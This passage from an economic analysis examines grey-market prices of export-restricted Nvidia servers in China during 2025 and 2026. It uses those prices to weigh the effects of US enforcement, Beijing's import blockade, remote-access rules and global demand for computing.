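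Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips rises from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. In H100-equivalents it rises faster, from 159,000 to 480,000, because the newer chips are much more powerful. If better enforcement had been the main reason for the higher B200 premium, fewer chips should have arrived. The medians suggest stronger demand, from buyers who wanted the new generation of chips and buyers who could no longer get the H20. This is only moderate evidence because the estimates have wide intervals.

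Chinese policy was already affecting the market in 2025, when Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed sales of the chip again in July. Epoch AI could not tell whether grey-market sales recovered as a result. Within months the same sequence began with the much more powerful H200, and this time resellers quoted prices as it unfolded.

### A premium over a price nobody could pay

Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that the grey market was supplying H200s to Chinese buyers before either government allowed it. One professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,400 each. That average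 isn't limited to H200s, but it comes from purchase records rather than sellers' quotes.

In December 2025 President Trump allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. According to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), Nvidia planned to charge these customers about $27,000 a chip, or 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module. Grey-market sellers were asking just over 1.75 million yuan, 17 percent more. Chinese companies considered the official price attractive, since a module of H20s had cost 1.2 million yuan and offered about a sixth of the performance. They ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

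Beijing had not yet agreed to any of this. In early January its officials asked some technology companies to halt their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Customs officers then held H200s at the border. Later that month, a reseller said a server with eight H200s was selling for about 2.3 million yuan ($330,000), according to the South China Morning Post's *China tech's GPU dilemma*. The newspaper put the premium at roughly 50 percent over the official list price in mainland China.

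That list price must be close to the 1.5 million yuan that Reuters had reported, because 2.3 million is 53 percent more. The premium therefore compares the grey-market price with what Nvidia planned to charge in China for chips that customs officers weren't letting in. The B200 premium used a price that American customers were paying.

The Chinese list price is an imperfect reference for other reasons too. If the US government's 25 percent cut comes out of the $27,000, then $6,750 of each chip's price is in effect an American export tax. Reuters also gave the price of a module, while the reseller quoted for a server, which also needs processors, memory and a case. Those parts may account for some of the 800,000-yuan difference.

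The premium would probably have been much smaller against an American reference price. Nvidia's official price for an H100 server was $280,000 to $300,000 in 2024. If an H200 server cost the same in the United States in January 2026, the reseller's price of $330,000 was a premium of 10 to 18 percent.

Changes in the Chinese price are more informative because they don't depend on the reference price. 中财网's *英伟达60万AI芯片积压香港 需求旺盛致价格暴涨* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in late October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. That implies a price of about 2 million yuan in October 2025. The table compares every H200 price with the planned list price, even though no such price existed in October 2025.

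| Date | Server | Grey-market price | Reference price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 | over 4 million yuan | about $303,000 (US, implied) | at least 85% |
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan | about $303,000 (US, implied) | about 50% |
| October 2025 | H200 | about 2 million yuan (implied) | 1.5 million yuan (planned for China) | 33% |
| End of December 2025 | H200 | over 1.75 million yuan | 1.5 million yuan (planned for China) | 17% |
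| January 2026 | H200 | 2.3 million yuan | 1.5 million yuan (planned for China) | 53% |
| Late October 2026 | H200 | over 6 million yuan | 1.5 million yuan (planned for China) | 300% |

Between October and the end of December 2025 the price fell by about an eighth, although no licensed H200s had arrived. The prospect of Nvidia's shipments may have been enough to lower it, because anyone holding smuggled H200s had a reason to sell before the shipments came and buyers had a reason to wait. The figures are rounded and come from different sources, so the actual fall may have been smaller.

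In the three weeks after that, the price rose by as much as 31 percent. World demand doesn't explain the jump, because most rents for AI chips fell to a low in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the American venture-capital firm a16z relayed in 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). Rents for H100s and B200s were at one point about 23 percent below their level at the start of the year.

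Chinese policy is a better explanation. It could have raised the price by increasing demand, because companies that had expected licensed chips went back to the grey market, and by reducing supply, because closer border inspections made H200s harder to smuggle in. Tom's Hardware reported that the inspections made smuggled H200s riskier to buy and their availability patchy. However, the January price is a single quote from a reseller who had received "a couple of inquiries" in two days.

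### Licences without deliveries

Beijing held back the chips to protect its own industry. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes a fear that H200 imports would make China's AI development depend again on a supply that Washington could cut off at will.

The US meanwhile licensed the export of far more chips than China would let in. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records that the Commerce Department normally keeps confidential. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department had approved just under 880,000. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the approvals included 300,000 AMD chips, in four lots of 75,000 for ByteDance, Tencent, DiDi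 and Kuaishou or their subsidiaries. At most 580,000 of the approved chips can therefore have been H200s. Nvidia's licences included 75,000 chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

The records, which date from May, list these sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had since begun but that there had been "very few", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

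Somewhat larger deliveries followed in the summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them and that China's planning agency was approving each purchase separately. Later that month, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

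By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong warehouses, according to 中财网, and Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite having some licences. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had placed about two million orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a newer chip that American rules allow Nvidia to sell in China. The article cites a data-centre executive who said Nvidia had told customers it was unlikely to ship the chip, and it attributes some of the demand for smuggled chips to licensed supplies that never came.

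The October price of 6 million yuan for an H200 server is weaker evidence of the effect of Beijing's blockade than the size of the premium suggests. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) noted that the price was a quote, not a recorded sale. The same article described a purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight such cards would cost about 3.5 million yuan. The comparison isn't exact because these cards are a version that plugs into an ordinary server, but the remaining 2.5 million yuan is a high price for the rest of the machine.

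Demand had also risen everywhere. H200 rents rose 143 percent between the start of 2026 and October, according to a16z's figures. The same percentage increase would have taken the January price of 2.3 million yuan to 5.6 million, close to the October quote. Most of the increase since January could therefore have happened without any change in Chinese or American policy. The 300 percent premium in the table is so large partly because its reference price is ten months old.

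Beijing could still lower the price of smuggled H200 servers faster than Washington could raise it. If every buyer could get a licensed server at the list price, few would pay much more for a smuggled one without support, whatever it had cost to smuggle. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 chips of all kinds into China in 2025, and the stock in Hong Kong is more than twice that. Some of this stock may lack an American licence, because the approvals up to May cover at most 580,000 H200s, but Beijing could admit the licensed part if Nvidia agreed to ship it. The premium on smuggled H200s would then probably collapse, and anyone using it to measure American enforcement would wrongly conclude that enforcement had collapsed.

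## B300 prices before and after the Supermicro prosecution

The B300 is a simpler case than the H200, because the US government had not offered to license it and no legal stock was waiting at the Chinese border. Its price in China doubled in about six months as US enforcement became visibly tougher. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion diversion scheme. This episode is the closest thing to a test of whether enforcement raises the premium, but demand for AI computing rose sharply at almost the same time.

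### From 4 million to 8 million yuan

At the end of April, Reuters reported in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from about 4 million in late 2025, according to four people in the industry. Two of them said the US price had risen over the same period from around $500,000 to about $550,000. In June, Chinese chip traders told the Financial Times that the price in China had passed 8 million yuan, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026).

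The yuan strengthened during these months, from about 7 to the dollar at the turn of the year to 6.83 at the end of April. The conversions in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* imply a rate of about 6.79 in June. The table uses the rate for each date and assumes the American price was the same in June as in April.

| Date | Chinese price | In dollars | US price | Gap | Premium |
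|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $571,000 | $500,000 | $71,000 | 14% |
| End of April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $1,025,000 | $550,000 | $475,000 | 86% |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1,178,000 | $550,000 | $628,000 | 114% |

The April figure may be a little high. Traders told Caijing magazine that quotes in Shenzhen that month ranged from 5.5 to 7 million yuan, and the lowest quote is a premium of only 46 percent.

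The late-2025 premium was barely more than China's 13 percent import tax. With the tax added, a $500,000 server comes to $565,000, or 3.96 million yuan. If the quote of 4 million yuan included the tax, sellers had about $6,000 left to cover freight, brokers, lost shipments and the risk of prison, which is implausibly little. More likely, they avoided the tax, left it out of their quotes or paid less than $500,000 for the server. Even a smuggler who paid for nothing but the servers would have lost money if more than 12 percent of his shipments failed to arrive. The diversion cost in late 2025 was therefore probably small.

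That conclusion depends on the American price. The Financial Times put the typical US retail price lower, at about $400,000, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Against that price, the premium in late 2025 was 43 percent, and a smuggler could have lost up to 30 percent of his shipments. Reuters and the Financial Times may have priced machines with different amounts of memory. The Reuters price is better for a comparison over time because its sources gave figures for both late 2025 and April 2026, and 财经杂志 also used $550,000. The choice of American price has much less effect on how much the gap between Chinese and American prices grew. From late 2025 to June, it grew by $557,000 with the Reuters figures and by $607,000 if the American price stayed at $400,000.

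### The case for enforcement

The timing of the price increase is consistent with the Supermicro charges having contributed to it. 陈悦琳 (2026) reported in *B300半年涨三倍*, a column on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, that a B300 server still cost 4 to 5 million yuan after the Spring Festival in mid-February. Most of the increase to 7 million yuan therefore happened in the ten weeks before the end of April, and the charges came about halfway through that period.

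People in the trade also blamed enforcement for the higher prices. Pan and colleagues' sources said prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure, and that chips became scarce after the March prosecution. In June, traders told the Financial Times that supplies had dwindled since Washington stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025. They added that Taiwan and Malaysia, two traditional transit points, had tightened their controls, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. James reported that both governments opened smuggling investigations after the Supermicro charges. One trader said "the loopholes have narrowed" and that dealing in the chips was becoming riskier for intermediaries.

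Narrower loopholes reduce the number of servers that arrive, and greater risk raises the cost of each one. The loss of supply could have been large, because a few channels seem to have carried much of the trade. In Epoch AI's list of known diversions from 2024 and 2025, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases made up almost 90 percent of the computing power. If prosecutors close a channel of that size, the price can jump even if the other routes cost no more to use than before.

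The traders' account has weaknesses. Sellers who have doubled their prices have an incentive to blame enforcement rather than admit to higher margins, and Reuters and the Financial Times may have interviewed some of the same people. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the surge directly to the arrest, but it relies on the four Reuters sources, so it adds no independent support. The timing also fits the account less well if enforcement took effect at the end of 2025, since the price had hardly moved by mid-February. Smugglers may have already had servers in transit, or the earlier investigations may have worried them less than the arrest of a senior executive did.

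### Demand rose in the same months

AI models use computing power to process each token, a small unit of text. The Chinese model developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that token usage in February and March was up to six or seven times its December level, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Pan and colleagues. Much of that growth came before the arrest.

Companies don't need six times as many chips to process six times as many tokens, because software improves. China also entered 2025 with many idle data centres, which could explain why server prices stayed flat until February while usage rose sharply. Data-centre owners may have served new customers with machines they already had, and bid for more only when those were full. Nobody has published the vacancy figures that would confirm this.

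Larger buyers were also entering the market. The leading Chinese technology companies had mostly stayed away from smuggled B200s in 2025, and in April 2026 many were still reluctant to hold Nvidia hardware on their own books. But an earlier column by 陈悦琳, dated 24 June, reported that big companies were buying thousands of B300 servers without hiding their identity. The August column relayed industry talk that another company in eastern China was pursuing an order of perhaps more than 10,000 servers. Ten thousand servers would contain 80,000 chips, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2025. Even an order several times smaller could move the price.

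Demand was growing outside China too. Rents for most AI chips rebounded sharply in April and May from their first-quarter low, according to the a16z figures relayed by 快科技. In June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported that B200 rents had risen 94 percent, from $2.63 to $5.10 per chip-hour. If the Chinese price of a B300 server had risen by the same percentage from late 2025, it would have reached 7.8 million yuan without any change in enforcement.

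American sale prices rose only 10 percent because sellers rationed their stock through waiting lists. The same article reported waits of 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000 chips. A buyer in the United States could pay the normal price and wait, while a buyer in Shenzhen who wanted a server immediately had to outbid others. Part of the June premium is therefore the price of skipping the wait, which American customers might also have paid if they could.

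Higher memory costs explain much less. They raise the price of a server everywhere, so they increase the premium only if the American reference price is out of date. *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026) reports that Nvidia's customers learned in August that some server systems would cost about 17 percent more from early 2027, mainly because of memory. If the American price of a B300 server had already risen by that much in June, to about $644,000, the premium would still have been 83 percent. The blocked H200 shipments probably mattered more, because customers who had expected a legal chip went back to the grey market.

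### Chips that were already in China

A100 servers are a useful comparison because many were already in China. Nvidia sold the chip there until the controls began in 2022, and by 2024 sellers were offering it openly on the shopping sites Taobao and Xiaohongshu, according to Tom's Hardware. James reported that the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan (about $88,000) in June 2026.

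When such a server is resold from one Chinese data centre to another, it does not cross a border again, so customs officers in Malaysia cannot seize it, and the seller does not have to deceive an American supplier. The diversion cost of the sale is close to zero, so nearly all of the $59,000 increase was scarcity rent for the owner.

B300s that had arrived before the spring gained value in the same way. One investor told 财经杂志 that they had built a data centre in Guizhou with friends in 2025, equipped it with about 512 H200s, 64 B300s and 128 H100s, and rented all of it to a large internet company. The investor's biggest regret was not buying more servers while they were cheap. An owner who paid 4 million yuan for a B300 server in 2025 and sold it for 8 million in June 2026 made 4 million yuan from the shortage, because the 2025 price already included the cost of smuggling.

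But the price of old stock can also rise because new stock has become more expensive to bring in. Suppose smuggling a B300 server did cost $500,000 more in June than in late 2025. Owners of existing B300s could then charge the higher price, and buyers who could no longer afford one would bid up A100s. A100 owners would earn a rent even if sellers of newly smuggled B300s earned none.

If the two machines were perfect substitutes, a doubling of the B300 price would only double the A100 price. The A100 price tripled, which suggests that some buyers couldn't get B300s at the quoted price, or that demand for computing had risen independently. But the prices of older machines are also more sensitive to rental rates, because running costs take up more of what the machines earn. If an A100 server costs $1.50 an hour to run, a two-thirds increase in the rental rate, from $2.25 to $3.75 an hour, triples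 what the owner keeps. The A100 price is therefore strong evidence of a shortage inside China, but it can't show how much of the B300 price was economic rent.

The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, also supports the scarcity explanation. Its grey-market price rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 in June. The earlier price, about $7,100, was 17 percent below the card's American launch price of $8,565 and the same as the price of the RTX 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had made for legal sale in China. Tom's Hardware's *why nobody is buying nvidia 6000d in china* attributed the 6000D's failure partly to the abundance of cheap, powerful gaming cards on the grey market. Smuggling such cards evidently cost very little at the time.

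By June, Nvidia's marketplace listed the RTX 6000 Pro at $13,250, according to GizChina's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250*. The Chinese price of 130,000 yuan was about $19,100, a premium of 44 percent. If the American price was still at its launch level in January, its rise since then accounts for about 40 percent of the increase in China. The rest was specific to China, and scarcity probably caused much of it. The card's price rose by a larger percentage than the server's. If the risk of getting caught were the main cause, it should have risen by a smaller percentage, because a single card is far easier to hide than a server.

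| Product | Earlier price | June 2026 price | Increase | Increase outside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | 4 million yuan | over 8 million yuan | over 100% | 10% (US sale price, to April) |
| A100 server | 200,000 yuan | up to 600,000 yuan | up to 200% | not reported |
| RTX 6000 Pro card | 50,000 yuan | up to 130,000 yuan | up to 160% | 55% (official price since launch) |

The two largest increases, for the A100 and the RTX 6000 Pro, are partly an effect of reporting, because their June prices are the highest quotes that traders gave. No source gives an American sale price for A100 servers, but rents offer a rough comparison. One-year leases for the newer H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 per chip-hour, or 38 percent, according to 中财网. From May to November, A100 rents rose by clearly less than the 28 percent increase for B200s, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. World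 demand alone is therefore unlikely to have tripled the price of an A100 server. Something in China made old chips much scarcer, but the A100 price isn't enough to tell whether the cause was American enforcement, Chinese customs or the growth of Chinese AI services.

### The end of the rental discount

In September 2024, small Chinese cloud companies rented out A100 servers at a 40 percent discount, which was gone by June 2026. James reports that a Financial Times survey found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones. 方 (2026) reported in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that by early December, Chinese B300 rents had risen nearly 10 percent in a few weeks while American ones fell.

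American rents had been rising too, so Chinese rents must have risen much faster to catch up. If the 40 percent discount still existed in late 2025 and American rents then rose 38 percent, like the H100 leases, Chinese rents would have had to reach 2.3 times their late-2025 level to match them. Nobody measured the discount in late 2025, though, and some of the catching up may have happened earlier.

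The B300 rents reported in April were high enough to justify paying far more than 4 million yuan. Companies that could no longer afford to buy were paying up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,800) a month on one-year contracts, or $4.76 per chip-hour. At that rent, an owner would recover a purchase price of 4 million yuan in 21 months, or 7 million in 37, before running costs. A buyer who expected the rent to last four years could pay 7 million yuan and still have 2.1 million left for electricity, interest and repairs.

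Demand may not be the only cause of the price increase. If enforcement keeps servers out, would-be buyers rent instead, and rents rise too. But at these rents a buyer could expect to earn back 7 million yuan, so a seller could charge that much even if his own costs had not risen.

### How much was left for risk

If smugglers earned no rent, the cost formula implies that they would have had to lose about 3 percent of shipments to explain the late-2025 price and about 28 percent to explain the June price. As before, this assumes $30,000 for handling and a punishment that costs the smuggler the equivalent of $950,000 for each server lost. Within half a year, the authorities would have had to start stopping roughly ten times as large a share of shipments.

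Smugglers may instead have become more afraid of prison while still losing few machines. If they lost only 5 percent of shipments, replacing lost hardware and paying for handling would bring the cost of a delivered server to about $610,000. The remaining $568,000 of the price would have to compensate them for the risk of prosecution, or about $57 million on a consignment of 100 servers. An executive at a server maker might demand that much after seeing a peer arrested, but someone else would probably do the work for less.

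People at the bottom of the smuggling chain worked for far less. One courier told 财经杂志 that he brought a B300 server from Japan to China in March and another in April, so at least one route remained open after the Supermicro charges. A friend had told him the machines were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each, and he thought 10,000 yuan would be a fair fee. He later learned that the pair would have sold for more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen. He had previously gone to prison for smuggling leopard cubs, and the discovery frightened him.

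His fee is a poor measure of the going rate, because he didn't know what he was carrying. But it is consistent with the magazine's conclusion that most of the profit went to transit companies outside China that could obtain the servers. These companies risk prosecution, and they probably charged more for that risk after March. They also controlled a supply that had shrunk just as customers began ordering by the thousand, so most of the $557,000 increase in the gap was probably scarcity rent. Enforcement helped create that rent by closing channels, but it probably raised the cost of moving a server by much less than the gap grew.

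## The remote-access rule of November 2026 and the three-million-dollar server

A B300 server that cost just over 8 million yuan in China in June 2026 cost about 22 million by late November. In November the United States restricted the main legal alternative to smuggling, which was to rent chips in a third country and use them over the internet. But most of the price increase came before the rule, and the rule seems to have pushed prices down outside China.

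### Renting instead of smuggling

Until November, American controls governed where a chip went but mostly not who used it. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) said that Nvidia chips could sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in." This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

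Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia's first audit located about 86,000 of the chips, and Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them. Even 86,000 equals nearly a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2025.

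Rentals abroad also held down the price of smuggled servers. A Chinese company that could rent servers in Johor at world rates had little reason to pay much more for a smuggled one at home, unless it worried about secrecy, slow connections or Chinese rules on moving data.

Nvidia tightened its own terms before the government acted. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that early in November the company told cloud partners to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A provider with $80 million of revenue from China and $20 million from elsewhere would have to add $63 million outside China or give up about $61 million in China.

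### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It added, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

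Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two measures that affect the grey market. One, which applies worldwide, requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

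"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers. It takes fewer than fifty B300 servers to exceed it. Operators must add up the computing power of data centres they run as one network, so they can't avoid the limit by spreading Chinese customers over several buildings.

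The measure also applies to chips already abroad. An owner who switches servers from local customers to Chinese ones needs a licence if the total passes the limit. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions."

The other measure requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This is probably the more important change for smugglers, because Malaysia and Thailand lie on the usual routes to China, and a front company there could previously order servers without anyone in Washington reviewing the sale.

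Suppliers went further than the rule required. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably the four that the rule names. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

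### From 8 million yuan to 22 million

The South China Morning Post reported in late November that a B300 server cost about 22 million yuan, or $3 million, up from 15 million yuan some months earlier. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by other reports from the autumn, 22 million yuan is closer to $3.3 million.

The Washington Post found similar prices in Shenzhen. *NEW: Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) relayed the Post's 25 November report that vendors were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server, up from $2 million two months before. One vendor in the Huaqiangbei electronics market, who gave his name as Cheng, said that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years. These figures are asking prices quoted to a journalist, and the Post could not authenticate the hardware, so the machines may not have been genuine or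 even in stock.

Prices were already close to this level before the government announced its rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a price of $2.8 million on 9 November. That figure fits the other quotes only if it refers to a single server. The headline calls the product a "rack", but Nvidia's largest racks hold nine servers' worth of chips, which would cost about $5 million even at American prices.

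| Date (2026) | Reported price | In dollars | Premium over $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | over 8 million yuan | $1.18 million | 114% |
| September | over 15 million yuan | $2.24 million | 307% |
| Late September (as recalled in November) | $2 million | $2 million | 264% |
| Early November | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | 409% |
| Late November | about 22 million yuan | $3–3.3 million | 445–497% |
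| 25 November | $3–3.4 million | $3–3.4 million | 445–518% |

Between June and early November the price rose by about $1.6 million, and by the end of November it had risen another $200,000 to $600,000. So 73 to 89 percent of the increase since June came before the announcement. The share is 57 to 80 percent if measured from late September, when the price was $2 million.

The rule may still have caused some of the earlier increase. Morrison Foerster notes that people in the industry generally anticipated parts of it, and a company that expects to lose its foreign rentals will look for servers at home before it has to. Nvidia's 51 percent limit may have had a similar effect if partners heard about it before the press did. Neither is likely to explain why the price nearly doubled between June and September. World demand doesn't explain it either, since rents for B200s rose only 28 percent between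 May and November.

Chinese rents also make it doubtful that many buyers paid $3 million. At the April rent of up to 190,000 yuan a month, an owner would need almost ten years to recover 22 million yuan, before paying for electricity or repairs. Even if rents had doubled since then, it would take nearly five years, and the chips would be well out of date by then. A landlord would buy at that price only if he expected rents to rise steeply once foreign rentals ended in February.

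A company developing its own AI model might have a better reason to pay $3 million for a server, because it may lose more from months of delay than from overpaying for a few dozen servers. But such companies can also rent inside China. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, according to Chinese financing filings described by Grunewald. Moonshot disputes the filings. As long as domestic rentals are available near the April rate, sales at $3 million are probably rare and limited to buyers with urgent needs.

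### Six times the American price, or two and a half

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Post that the same server sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. The $3 million price is five to six times that, which is the markup in Ferreira's headline.

Public listings for B300 servers, however, run from $770,000 to $1.2 million, so a price of $3 million is a premium of only 150 to 290 percent.

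| Reference price | Multiple at $3 million | Premium | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 6.0 | 500% | $2.50 million |
| $600,000 | 5.0 | 400% | $2.40 million |
| $770,000 | 3.9 | 290% | $2.23 million |
| $1.2 million | 2.5 | 150% | $1.80 million |

Both sets of prices may be accurate, because they probably describe different purchases. A customer who orders from an authorised maker pays around $550,000 but may wait a year or more, while a reseller with a machine in stock can charge more. The listings may also include more memory, storage or networking equipment. Like the Shenzhen quotes, they are asking prices.

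The better reference price depends on the question. For measuring what the controls cost a buyer in Shenzhen, who gets a server quickly, the relevant comparison is the price of a server available quickly elsewhere. On that basis, $220,000 to $650,000 of the difference between $3 million and $550,000 would exist without the controls, because buyers everywhere pay extra for immediate delivery.

How much a smuggler had left for costs and profit depends on the price he paid. A front company with an allocation from a server maker may have paid $550,000, while one that bought from another reseller may have paid twice that. The higher reference price makes the premium smaller, but that doesn't mean smugglers earned less.

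### The border gap

The border gap replaces the American reference price with the price in the third country that a server would leave from:

G = P(China) − P(third country)

If smugglers compete and earn no scarcity rent, the cost formula from the first section gives the size of the gap:

G = (h + s × P(third country))/(1 − s) + r

As before, h is handling, s is the share of shipments lost and r is the payment for the risk of prosecution. The server's price no longer appears, except as the cost of replacing the machines smugglers lose.

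Suppose that smugglers spend $30,000 on handling each server, charge $50,000 for the risk and lose 5 percent of shipments. A B300 server that costs $600,000 in Malaysia then costs about $713,000 in Shenzhen, a border gap of $113,000. If a worldwide shortage raises the Malaysian price to $900,000 while American manufacturers keep their official price at $550,000 and let waiting lists grow, the Shenzhen price rises to $1.03 million. The premium over the American price goes from 30 to 87 percent, although smuggling is no harder than before. The border gap rises by only $16,000, because each lost server is more expensive to replace.

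When only a fixed number of servers can cross the border, competition among Chinese buyers sets the Chinese price, so the cancellation is less exact. Subtracting one price from the other still removes much of the effect of a worldwide rise in demand for computing, because that rise increases prices on both sides.

Nobody has published a series of third-country prices for B300 servers, but the trade in stranded stock is one possible source. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a reseller who claimed to have machines ready to ship to Russia and was nervous about the new rule.

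Nanos and colleagues used customs records for Indonesia and Malaysia to calculate an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per server shipped. They take this as a sign that many were AI servers, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that cost far less. The AI servers must therefore have been worth more than the average. But importers who owe 13 percent tax on the declared value have a reason to understate it, so these figures don't establish what a B300 server cost in Malaysia.

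The public listings may be the closest substitute. If a server for immediate delivery also costs $770,000 to $1.2 million in Southeast Asia, the border gap in late November was between $1.8 million and $2.2 million at the $3 million price. In June, the gap was at most about $628,000, the difference between the Chinese and American prices, unless servers were cheaper in Southeast Asia than in the United States. The gap therefore nearly tripled in five months, even using the $1.2 million reference price for November. If Malaysian sellers were already charging well over $550,000 in June, it grew by more.

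### What happened outside China

Prices inside and outside China diverged after the rule. Three people told CNBC that sellers outside China were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said a seller gave the rule as its reason for selling. The other two said the original buyers were data-centre operators who had planned to serve Chinese customers remotely.

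Data centres in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers, and rents there dipped. Stan gives no figure for the drop. B300 rents in China were rising at about the same time, and a worldwide shortage can't explain both changes.

A wider gap means either that getting servers across the border has become more expensive or that too few can cross to satisfy Chinese buyers. Like the premium, the gap alone can't show which. The rule may have caused both, because it made front companies in Malaysia easier to prosecute, cut off their deliveries, and gave Chinese firms that had been renting abroad a reason to buy at home.

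The gap is so large that smugglers' costs alone are unlikely to explain it. If smugglers earned no scarcity rent, paid $550,000 for each server and faced punishment equivalent to $950,000 for each one lost, they would have to lose 61 percent of shipments to explain a price of $3 million. If they paid $1.2 million per server, the figure would still be 45 percent. The same calculation for June gave 28 percent. Losses on that scale should have produced many seizures and made sellers hard to find, but Ferreira described finding restricted chips in Shenzhen as a matter of asking the right person.

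Staffing doesn't suggest a sudden increase in policing either. Shalev reported that the Commerce Department had moved export-control agents onto the security detail of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Other agencies also investigate smuggling, and moving a few agents may make little difference, but the premium can evidently exceed 400 percent without a fully staffed enforcement office.

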